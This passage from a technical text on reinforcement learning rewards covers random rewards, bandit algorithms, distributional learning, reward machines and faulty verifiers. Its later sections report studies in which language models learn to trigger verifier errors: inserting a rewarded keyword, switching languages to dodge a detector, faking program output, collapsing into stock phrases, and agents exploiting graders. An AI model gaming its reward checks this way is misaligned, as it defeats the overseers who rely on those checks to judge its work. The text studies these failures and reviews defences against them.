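Their best argument is that separate estimates keep information that a single total loses. Suppose the van's operator decides that a complaint should offset 2 parcels instead of 4. An agent with separate estimates for parcels and complaints can immediately recalculate the slow route's value as 5 − 2 = 3 and the fast route's as 8 − 4 = 4, and switch to the fast route. An agent that learned only the old totals, 1 and 0, has to start learning again. Separate estimates also let the operator check which trade-off led to a bad decision. These advantages remain even when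 a single reward could express the goal perfectly.

The argument from biology is weaker. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have many drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and that the brain values food more or less depending on hunger. But a single reward function can also vary the value of food in this way if the state includes how hungry the animal is. They also accept that evolution produced these drives by optimising for reproductive fitness alone, which supports Silver and colleagues' view that one objective can give rise to many. They reply that engineers can build several objectives into an agent directly and shouldn't wait for it to develop them.

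Vamplew and colleagues also raise a safety concern, comparing the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. A vector reward lets a designer add safety as a separate objective and give it a limit or priority that no weighted sum can express. A vector doesn't help with an objective nobody thought to include, and someone still has to decide how to trade off conflicting objectives.

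## Rewards drawn at random

Researchers use the phrase "probabilistic reward" for at least four different things:

- The environment draws the reward at random. For example, a slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise.
- A verifier sometimes misreports the correct reward. A correct answer should receive 1, but a faulty checker gives it 0 three times in ten.
- The reward is itself a probability. A second model estimates that an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, and the answer receives 0.7.
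- An algorithm reads the reward as a log-probability. A response with a reward of 2 should then be e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as one with a reward of 1.

The slot machine, the faulty checker and the second model all give an average reward of 0.7. But the designer intended the slot machine to give some zeros, while the checker gives them by mistake. This section covers only rewards that the environment draws at random, and later sections cover the rest.

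### Why only the mean affects the best policy

A stochastic reward is a random draw from the distribution p(r | s, a). The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected return is

E[R₁] + γE[R₂] + γ²E[R₃] + …

Each term depends only on the mean reward for each state and action and on how often the policy reaches that state and takes that action. If two reward functions have the same means, every policy has the same value under both.

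Suppose the exit of the corridor gives a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always giving 1. The mean is still 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, but the variance rises from 0 to 0.5 × (2 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0 − 1)² = 1. The shortest route now has a return of 1.62 or 0, which still averages 0.81.

This assumes that the reward doesn't affect what happens next. If the agent had to spend 1 to open a second door, it couldn't open it after receiving 0. Replacing the sure reward with a coin toss would then change the transition probabilities as well.

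### What randomness costs

An agent that doesn't know the means has to estimate them, and random rewards make this slow. Suppose one lever of a slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5. If they paid a fixed 0.6 and 0.5, one pull of each would show which is better. With random payments, there is about a one in four chance that the worse lever has more wins after ten pulls of each.

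Statisticians often plan a test to have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of pulls of each lever is then about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385,

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and the middle bracket adds the two variances. The gap is squared, so telling 0.55 from 0.5 takes about four times as many pulls.

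A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, may never collect enough data to find the best action. In their ten-armed test problems, Sutton and Barto gave every reward a variance of 1. The greedy method found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first samples of the best action were low and it never tried that action again. Its average reward was about 1 per step, while the best possible was about 1.55. With no variance, one try would reveal each action's value, and the greedy method might do best.

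### Thompson sampling

A Bernoulli bandit is a bandit whose actions pay 1 with a fixed, unknown probability and 0 otherwise. William Thompson proposed a method for such problems in 1933, for choosing between treatments in clinical trials. It works as follows:

1. For each action, keep a probability distribution over its unknown success probability. A usual choice is the beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which has a mean of α/(α + β). Beta(1, 1) treats all success probabilities as equally likely.
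2. Draw one random number from each action's distribution.
3. Take the action with the highest number.
4. Add 1 to that action's α after a success, or to its β after a failure.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions. The table compares Thompson sampling with ε-greedy at ε = 0.1.

| Action | Successes / tries | Distribution | Mean | ε-greedy chooses it | Thompson sampling chooses it |
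|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 / 1,000 | Beta(601, 401) | 0.60 | 93% | 82% |
| 2 | 400 / 1,000 | Beta(401, 601) | 0.40 | 3% | 0% |
| 3 | 2 / 5 | Beta(3, 4) | 0.43 | 3% | 18% |

Actions 2 and 3 have similar means, but action 2 is almost certainly worse than action 1, while action 3 has an 18% chance of being better. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far. If action 3 succeeds, the probability of choosing it again rises to about 29%. If it fails, that probability drops to about 10%.

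In step 2, the algorithm draws a plausible success probability, not a plausible reward. Russo and colleagues warn that people often confuse the two. More data narrows the distribution over the success probability, but the reward from a lever that pays 60% of the time stays just as unpredictable after a thousand pulls.

The method also works for rewards between 0 and 1. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), after a reward of 0.7, for example, the algorithm records a success with probability 0.7 and a failure otherwise. This adds noise but does not change the mean, which is all the algorithm needs.

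In an MDP, an action also affects later rewards, so a distribution over the next reward isn't enough. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, draw a plausible set of optimal action values and use it to choose actions. Fixed rewards make this harder because each observed step then gives an exact equation for the values, and random sampling almost never finds values that satisfy it. The paper therefore allows for a small artificial error in the equations and adjusts it during training.

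### Regret

In bandit problems, regret is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best action. Each other action adds to the regret its gap Δ, the difference between the best mean reward and its own, multiplied by the expected number of times the agent chooses it.

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower limit on regret for algorithms that do well on every problem of this kind. In a long run of T pulls, such an algorithm must choose a worse lever at least about (ln T)/d times, where d measures how hard it is to tell the two reward distributions apart. For success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6,

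d = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204.

With T = 10,000, that is about 450 pulls of the worse lever, for a regret of 45. With T = 1,000,000, it is about 680 pulls, for a regret of 68. Most of the regret comes early, and the number of pulls is similar to the 385 from the statistical test.

*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) proves that the regret of Thompson sampling is at most 1 + ε times this lower limit, for any small ε, plus a term that doesn't grow with T. The paper compares this with a bound for UCB1, which chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate. For these two levers and T = 10,000, the UCB1 bound is 737, more than the 500 that choosing levers at random would lose. A regret bound is an upper limit, so actual regret can be much lower.

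They also proved a bound that holds for any gaps and grows as √(NT ln T) for N actions. The square root comes from two limits on the loss. Detecting a gap of Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² tries that each lose Δ on average, for a total loss of about 1/Δ. The agent also can't lose more than TΔ, which is small when the gap is tiny. The worst case is where these two limits are equal, at Δ = 1/√T, and both are √T.

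### Learning automata

Before most of this theory existed, engineers and psychologists studied simpler learners, called learning automata, that store only the probability of choosing each action. Sutton and Barto trace them to the Russian mathematician Michael Tsetlin's work in the 1960s, and some of the ideas to William Estes's 1950 statistical theory of learning.

*Extended Distributed Learning Automata* (2013) gives the standard update rules. After a success, they raise the chosen action's probability from p to p + a(1 − p), where a is a learning rate, and multiply the other probabilities by 1 − a. After a failure, the linear reward-penalty rule lowers the chosen action's probability, while the linear reward-inaction rule changes nothing.

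With the two levers above, the reward-penalty rule eventually chooses the better one only 0.5/(0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 56% of the time, because that lever also fails often and each failure lowers the probability of choosing it again. The rule earns an average of 0.556 per pull, compared with 0.55 for random choice. *Improving the Speed of Response of Learning Algorithms Using Multiple Models* (2015) calls a rule "expedient" if it does better than random choice in the long run, which is a low standard.

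Under the reward-inaction rule, the better lever's probability rises on average by a × p(1 − p) × (0.6 − 0.5) per pull. This expression has the same form as the policy gradient for one question. The rule eventually settles on one lever, which can be the worse one. With a learning rate of a = 0.5, three early wins in a row raise the worse lever's probability from 0.5 to 0.94. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) notes that a small enough learning rate makes the chance of settling on the worse lever as small as one likes, though it also slows learning.

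### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates how likely each possible return is, rather than only the average. If Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in state s, the Bellman equation becomes

Z(s, a) = R + γZ(S′, A′),

where the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. R, S′ and A′ are the random reward, next state and next action. In the corridor with the coin toss at the exit, the return of the last move is 2 or 0, that of the middle move is 1.8 or 0, and that of the first move is 1.62 or 0. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, averaging Z gives back the ordinary value Q.

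The distribution of rewards contains information that their means do not. Suppose two consecutive steps each give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, without discounting. If the two rewards are independent, the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. If they always match, it is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and if they always differ, it is exactly 1. The mean total is 1 in all three cases.

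For a fixed policy, applying the equation repeatedly converges to the correct distributions. *Anticipatory Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this result in terms of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Each application is a contraction, as in value iteration.

When the agent also improves its policy, the usual method still chooses the next action with the highest mean. The means converge as in Q-learning, but the distributions may not. If the agent must choose between a certain reward of 1 and a coin toss for 2 or 0, a tiny change in the estimated means can switch its choice and so change the entire predicted distribution.

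A network has to represent the distribution in some finite form. The categorical version of DQN, which Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos introduced in 2017, assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of returns. If 1.5 and 2 are neighboring values in the set, for example, the algorithm splits the probability of a target return of 1.8 between them, with 40% going to 1.5 and 60% to 2, which preserves the mean. Quantile methods fix the probabilities and learn the returns instead.

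### Why it can help when only the mean counts

If a table held a separate, exact entry for every state and action, distributional learning would give the same means as Q-learning and so the same choices. Any improvement in average return must therefore come from how a neural network learns. One plausible reason is that predicting a distribution requires the network to represent more about each state. An ordinary DQN learns to predict the same value for a certain return of 1 and a coin toss between 2 and 0, but a distributional one has to predict a different distribution for each, and what it learns may be useful elsewhere. Another plausible reason is that an unusual return produces a large correction under squared error, whereas a correction to a predicted probability has a fixed maximum size.

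There is better evidence that distributional reinforcement learning helps than there is for either explanation of why. *Learning to Play* reports good results for distributional DQN on Atari games. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the approach can improve both the policy and the course of training, especially where outcomes vary meaningfully. *Learning to Play* also describes experiments in which dopamine levels in mice matched distributional algorithms. This supports the hypothesis that the brain represents a range of possible rewards, but it doesn't explain the Atari results.

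*A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the approach to average reward, where the discounted equation no longer applies. It is less obvious which distribution the agent should learn in this setting. If each toss of a fair coin gives a reward of 2 or 0, the long-run average is almost certainly 1, so the distribution of that average would not show how the individual rewards vary.

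### Choices that take risk into account

The distribution is directly useful when the designer cares about more than the mean. Suppose the coin's prize rises from 2 to 2.4, so the toss has a mean of 1.2. An agent that maximises the mean prefers the toss to a sure reward of 1. An agent that maximises the average of its worst 5% of outcomes takes the sure reward, because that average is 0 for the toss and 1 for the sure reward. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* applies the approach to health care, where it penalises differences between the predicted distributions of clinically similar patients.

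A distribution of returns doesn't show how reliable the agent's estimates are. If a lever has given a reward of 1 on its first two pulls, an agent may predict a reward of 1 every time, with no apparent risk. A cautious designer therefore also needs a measure of uncertainty about the estimates, such as the beta distributions in Thompson sampling.

### Reward machines with noisy rewards

A reward machine, such as the one for coffee and tea, normally gives a fixed reward for each move between its internal states. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) replaces each fixed reward with a distribution. In the paper's mining example, an agent has to find equipment, collect gold or platinum, and take it to a market. The reward depends on the ore's purity and the market price, which both vary at random.

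If the agent knows the machine, Q-learning works unchanged. Two machines with the same expected rewards provably have the same best policy, which is another case of the rule about means. Inferring the machine from experience is harder. If the same events lead to a reward of 0.95 on one trip and 1 on the next, no machine with fixed rewards can fit both. Small random differences between other trips can also make the learner add internal states that have nothing to do with the task.

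The agent could remove the noise by averaging the rewards from many repetitions of each trip, but it would have to repeat the same sequence of events on demand. Corazza and colleagues instead assume that the agent knows how far a reward can be from its mean. A constraint solver looks for the smallest machine whose mean rewards are within that distance of every observed reward, and the algorithm refines the means as more data arrives.

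The method needs rewards with different means to be distinguishable despite the noise. It could fail, for example, if one reward ranges from 0 to 1 and another from 0.1 to 0.2, because the wider range covers the narrower one. In ten runs on the mining task, the new method learned faster than a method that averaged rewards over 20 repetitions, while a method for fixed rewards ran out of time. On a farming task with random changes of state, the averaging method got stuck even when it needed only five repetitions of the same sequence. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

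### Reward machines with noisy event detectors

The rewards may be exact while the agent is unsure which events have occurred. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an office with 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. A sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When it reports coffee, the probability that the agent has really found some is

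0.99 × 2 / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

More than a third of the reports are false, because squares without coffee are much more common than squares with it. The agent therefore keeps a probability for each internal state of the machine and bases its actions on these probabilities. To learn the machine, the method samples ten possible histories of events from each noisy record. It then looks for a simple machine that fits the more credible histories.

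The tests used sensor reports that were 100%, 90% or 80% reliable. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first required events were noisy. The method usually did about as well as an agent with a correct, hand-written reward machine, though it took longer to learn. A method that ignored the noise did much worse once the sensors became unreliable. A network with memory but no reward machine failed on all three office tasks.

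When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the hand-written one. With the hand-written machine, small probabilities of having finished the task added up over many steps and could end the attempt too early. The learned machine accumulated them more slowly.

With 80% reliable sensors, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but began to struggle with four and did far worse with five. If each required detection is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all are right falls from 51% for three places to 33% for five. Parac and colleagues assume that the agent knows for certain when an attempt has ended and whether it succeeded, so their results apply to errors about events during an attempt, not to errors in the final reward.

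## Rewards that are sometimes wrong

A faulty verifier gives some rewards by mistake, and the learner cannot distinguish these from correct rewards. The harm depends partly on how often the verifier is wrong, but more on whether the policy can learn to cause the mistakes.

### False positives, false negatives and J

A verifier can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. Let r* be the intended reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let r̃ be the emitted reward. The two error rates are

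ρ+ = P(r̃ = 1 | r* = 0) and ρ− = P(r̃ = 0 | r* = 1).

Suppose that these rates are the same for all wrong answers and for all correct ones. A wrong answer then receives ρ+ on average, and a correct one receives 1 − ρ−. The difference between these averages is

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−,

so a single formula covers both cases:

E[r̃ | r*] = ρ+ + J × r*.

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate. With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.3, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong answers receive 0.1, so J is 0.6.

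A policy with success probability p has an average emitted reward of ρ+ + Jp. If J is positive, this average rises with p, so the errors don't change which answer is best. In a task with several steps, the errors can change which policy is best, because ρ+ works like a constant added to every reward. If a verifier with these error rates checked every step in the corridor, an agent that waited forever would collect 0.1 per step, for a return of 1. The shortest route would return 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.7 ≈ 0.76.

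### Correcting the reward

Solving the formula for r* gives a corrected reward:

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ+)/J.

In the example, an emitted reward of 1 becomes 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and an emitted reward of 0 becomes −0.1/0.6 ≈ −0.17. Neither value is a true reward, but they average to the true reward for each kind of answer. A correct answer now averages 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × (−0.17) = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−0.17) = 0.

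Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, extended this correction to rewards with more than two levels and proved that Q-learning with corrected rewards converges to the optimal values. The correction increases variance. For two reward levels, their bound on the number of samples grows with 1/J², a factor of 2.8 at J = 0.6 and 100 at J = 0.1. They also estimated the error rates during training by comparing repeated rewards for the same state and action. This works only if the intended reward for that state and action is fixed. A slot machine's payouts vary anyway, so nobody could tell from them alone which zeros were mistakes.

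Correcting the rewards has no effect in GRPO, because its group normalisation cancels the correction. Suppose that two of eight responses have an emitted reward of 1. The corrected rewards, 1.5 and −0.17, have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.72, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as without the correction. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore bypasses the group normalisation and uses the corrected values directly as advantages.

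Because ρ+ is often hard to estimate and dividing by a small J increases the variance, they also propose a "forward" correction that needs only ρ−. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ− and rejected ones a weight of ρ− − 1, here 0.3 and −0.7. The average weight is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.6 for a wrong one. The difference is again J, so the expected update has the right direction.

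If the error rates are the same for every question, the uncorrected policy gradient already points in the right direction on average, so these corrections do less than their names suggest. The forward weights are the emitted reward minus a constant, 1 − ρ−. The first correction also subtracts a constant, ρ+, and then multiplies by 1/J. Subtracting a constant leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, and multiplying by a constant has the same effect as changing the learning rate. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, similarly describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The correction can matter more when error rates differ between questions, or when the length of an attempt varies, as in the corridor.

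### Rate or fate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether verifier errors only slow training down or also change where it ends. With GRPO, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the emitted rewards. In the one-parameter question example, the expected update to θ is therefore

p(1 − p) × J/σ.

Everything in this expression except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. p rises towards 1 if J is positive, drifts at random if J is 0, and falls towards 0 if J is negative. As long as J stays positive, errors in the reward affect how fast p approaches 1 but not where it ends up.

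Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about 1/J times as long, or twice as long at J = 0.5. In the formula, however, the effect of errors on the update also depends on p. With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.3, the update is 61% of its error-free size at p = 0.5, but only 19% at p = 0.01. When correct answers are rare, false positives make up most of the accepted answers and greatly increase σ.

The researchers tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for 10,239 problems with unit tests, flipping the test results at random. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run, groups of eight, and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first try.

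| J | ρ+ | ρ− | Problems solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

The results agree with the theory about direction. Training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, so the results don't show whether they would have caught up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

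The two runs with J = 0.3 differ because false positives did more harm than false negatives. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the formula gives an update 2.3 times as large with only false negatives as with only false positives, again because of σ. Near perfect accuracy, the theory predicts faster learning with only false positives, but this model never came close to that accuracy.

Random rewards, for which J is 0, have improved a model's accuracy, which does not fit the theory. In *Spurious Rewards*, which Gupta and Joshi discuss in their review, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that clipping strengthens habits the model already has.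 Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8%.

### When random errors lower final accuracy

Many training runs include a penalty, usually called a KL penalty, for moving away from a reference model. Training then settles where the effect of the reward balances the effect of the penalty. Verifier errors weaken the effect of the reward, so the trained model ends up closer to the reference model, and longer training doesn't correct this.

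El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that the final success probability is then strictly lower. In their analysis, each round of training changes p according to

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p_ref/(1 − p_ref)) + J/(βσ),

where p_ref is the reference model's success probability, β is the strength of the penalty and σ comes from the previous round. With p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1, which is a strong penalty, p settles at about 0.68 if the verifier makes no errors. With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.3, it settles at about 0.46. Both are better than the reference model, as the theory guarantees whenever J is positive.

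In the same researchers' experiments, random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. These runs used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, without clipping. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, so the set-up accounts for part of the loss.

In other experiments, models tolerated many more wrong rewards. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, even though J was 0.4.

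The effect of errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups or individual responses. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that flipping the rewards of up to 15% of groups kept the best validation result within 2 points of normal, while flipping those of 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because individual flips create updates where there should be none, such as when all eight responses in a GRPO group are correct. With a 10% chance of flipping each reward, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight is rejected, and if exactly one is, it receives an advantage of −2.65. Flipping the whole group would have no effect because all eight rewards would still be equal.

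A model may not improve with training even if J is positive for every kind of answer. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, ρ+ was 0.2 and ρ− was either 0.05 or 0.45, depending on the answer's format and the type of question. J was therefore at least 0.35, but uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

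The formula for J assumes that ρ+ and ρ− stay constant during training. This holds for random errors, but many verifiers make systematic errors that depend on a property of the response, such as its format or a particular word. The policy can learn to produce or avoid that property, which changes the error rates.

Suppose that a verifier accepts all correct answers, but also accepts any answer containing a certain word. At first, 20% of the model's answers are correct and don't contain the word, 8% are wrong and contain it, and 72% are wrong and don't contain it. The false positive rate ρ+ is then 0.08/0.8 = 0.1, the false negative rate ρ− is 0, and J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ− is 0.9, which looks excellent. But wrong answers with the word receive the same reward as correct answers, so training reinforces both. Using the word is also rewarded on questions that the model cannot solve. Once every answer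 contains the word, ρ+ is 1, J is 0, and the reward no longer distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

Egashira and colleagues studied such errors with sums of decimal numbers, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, mainly with DAPO, for up to 500 updates. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached roughly 90% with a correct verifier. The researchers then added one type of error at a time:

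| Error added to the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, usually a similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in English | A longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts answers close to the correct number | Plateau below the normal accuracy |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening word | Plateau |
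| Accepts any answer that names a certain programming language | Collapse |

The systematic false negatives did limited damage because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified. False negatives are worse when the model can't avoid them. For example, if a verifier rejects every answer in one subject, the model learns nothing about that subject.

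Gupta and Joshi report an accuracy of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the polite word was rewarded, and 0.6% when the name of the programming language was rewarded. The model still did the calculation when rewarded for the polite word. Rewarding the language's name led it to write what looked like a program, which it could not run, and then make up the result.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference using the conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger. Suppose that 20% of all responses are correct, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. If 40% of the responses containing a certain phrase are correct, the phrase's conditional advantage is about (0.4 − 0.2)/0.4 = +0.5. If only 10% are correct, it is −0.25. They tested many three-token phrases as triggers and found that common phrases with a negative conditional advantage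 led to collapse. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to lead to a plateau, even when they were rare at first, because learning to answer correctly also made them more common. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared during training and did no harm.

A verifier's error rate at the start of training can be misleading. In one test, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct number. Removing one half of this range lowered the initial error rate but reduced final accuracy, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range pushed the model towards always overestimating or always underestimating.

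### How often real verifiers are wrong

*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi, concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. It also compares the errors of different verifiers. The table shows three of the measurements, with J calculated from the two rates. The first two are for MATH-500, and the third comes from separate test sets that included deliberately corrupted answers.

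| Verifier | False positives (%) | False negatives (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 0 | 10.4 | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6 | 16.2 | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 2.0 | 39.2 | 0.59 |

Rule-based checkers reject correct answers mostly because of their format or notation. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct. The settings matter a great deal, since four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent answers. On general science questions, rule-based checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

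Unit tests usually err by accepting incorrect solutions, because they don't cover every case. For 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, an automated search found a known-incorrect solution that passed the tests. Replacement tests can make the opposite error and reject correct solutions. Of those written by language models, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution. Proof checkers are more reliable, but they verify only that a proof fits the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

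Language-model judges mostly accept too many responses, and some of their errors are easy to trigger. When a response contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B accepted it 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, and GPT-4o 14.6%. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. By one estimate, nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

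Nearly all these rates were measured on fixed sets of answers, but a model's answers change during training. One verifier that didn't use reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and only 17% of those from a strong one.

The review also compares models trained with these verifiers. With a judge that accepted stock phrases, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of one such phrase. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. By contrast, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on new problems. False positives did not become more common over 800 updates, apparently because the policy found no general way to trigger them.

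Wrong answer keys also cause reward errors that the policy cannot trigger, but these errors do more damage. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

### Remedies

Most remedies have evidence for only one kind of error. The table summarises the main ones that Gupta and Joshi review.

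| Remedy | Errors in the tests | Result | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the gradient | Random and format-dependent errors, real verifiers | Up to 6.7 points more in mathematics and 1.5 in code with reward models | Needs estimates of the error rates |
| A second verifier for rejected answers | False negatives of rule-based checkers | 2.6 to 2.8 points more | 6% more time per update; the second verifier's false positives are unknown |
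| Retraining a judge on known triggers | False positives that the policy had found | Prevented all eight collapses | Newly found triggers still worked 9% to 31% of the time |
| Repairing tests | Incomplete unit tests | Fixing the 18 worst sets removed about half of the false positives | Covers only what someone has checked |
| Securing the test environment | Agents that exploit the grader | Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% | Separate work for each environment; mostly evaluated outside training |
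| A trusted verifier for some updates | Plateaus and collapse | Prevented most plateaus at one update in ten, and collapse at one in two | The trusted verifier may be expensive |

Cai and colleagues compared several of these options. They began with a rule-based checker, then had a small language model recheck rejected answers. In a further version, they also used the rechecks to estimate ρ− for the forward correction. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks.

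| Model | Untrained | Rules only | Language-model judge only | Rules and rechecks | Rules, rechecks and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The full method was best for all four models, beating rules alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Rechecking without the correction was worse than rules alone for three of them, possibly because the small model added its own false positives. It is less clear that estimating ρ− caused the improvement, because the forward correction subtracts a constant and also bypasses GRPO's group normalisation. A fair test would need a run with uncorrected rewards and no normalisation.

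Gradient correction also has limits. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy falls when researchers overestimate the error rates and so divide by too small a J. The forward version was less sensitive to wrong estimates, but it failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys even with the true error rates. Nobody has tested either version on errors that a policy can learn to trigger, where a fixed ρ+ would soon be out of date.

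Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty verifier with a trusted one, and in most cases the model kept producing the trigger. Once every answer contained the trigger, the faulty verifier gave all responses the same reward, so it had no further effect. After that, only updates from the trusted verifier changed the model, which learned to combine the trigger with correct answers. With the keyword that caused collapse, using the trusted verifier for one update in ten only slowed the decline.

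Only seven of the reviewed studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's false positives and false negatives separately, on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training. They also recommend tracking accuracy with a more reliable verifier throughout, because the training reward can keep rising after true accuracy has begun to fall.

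## Probabilities used as rewards

A probability can be used in a reward in two ways. It can be the reward itself, as when a second model estimates the chance that an answer is correct. Or the policy can state a probability, such as its confidence in an answer, and receive a higher reward the closer that probability is to the truth. Training pushes the probability up in the first case and makes it more accurate in the second.

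Both uses raise the question of whether the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often its answers are correct. For example, if a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct.

### The probability of the reference answer

Many questions come with a written reference answer, but no program can reliably check free-form answers against it. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, therefore replaced the verifier with the language model's own probabilities:

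1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The training program removes the answer and puts the reference answer in its place.
3. The model computes the probability of each token of the reference answer, given the question, the reasoning and the earlier tokens.
4. The reward is the mean of these probabilities.

Reasoning that leads towards the reference answer makes the tokens of that answer more likely and so receives a higher reward, even if the model would have worded the answer differently.

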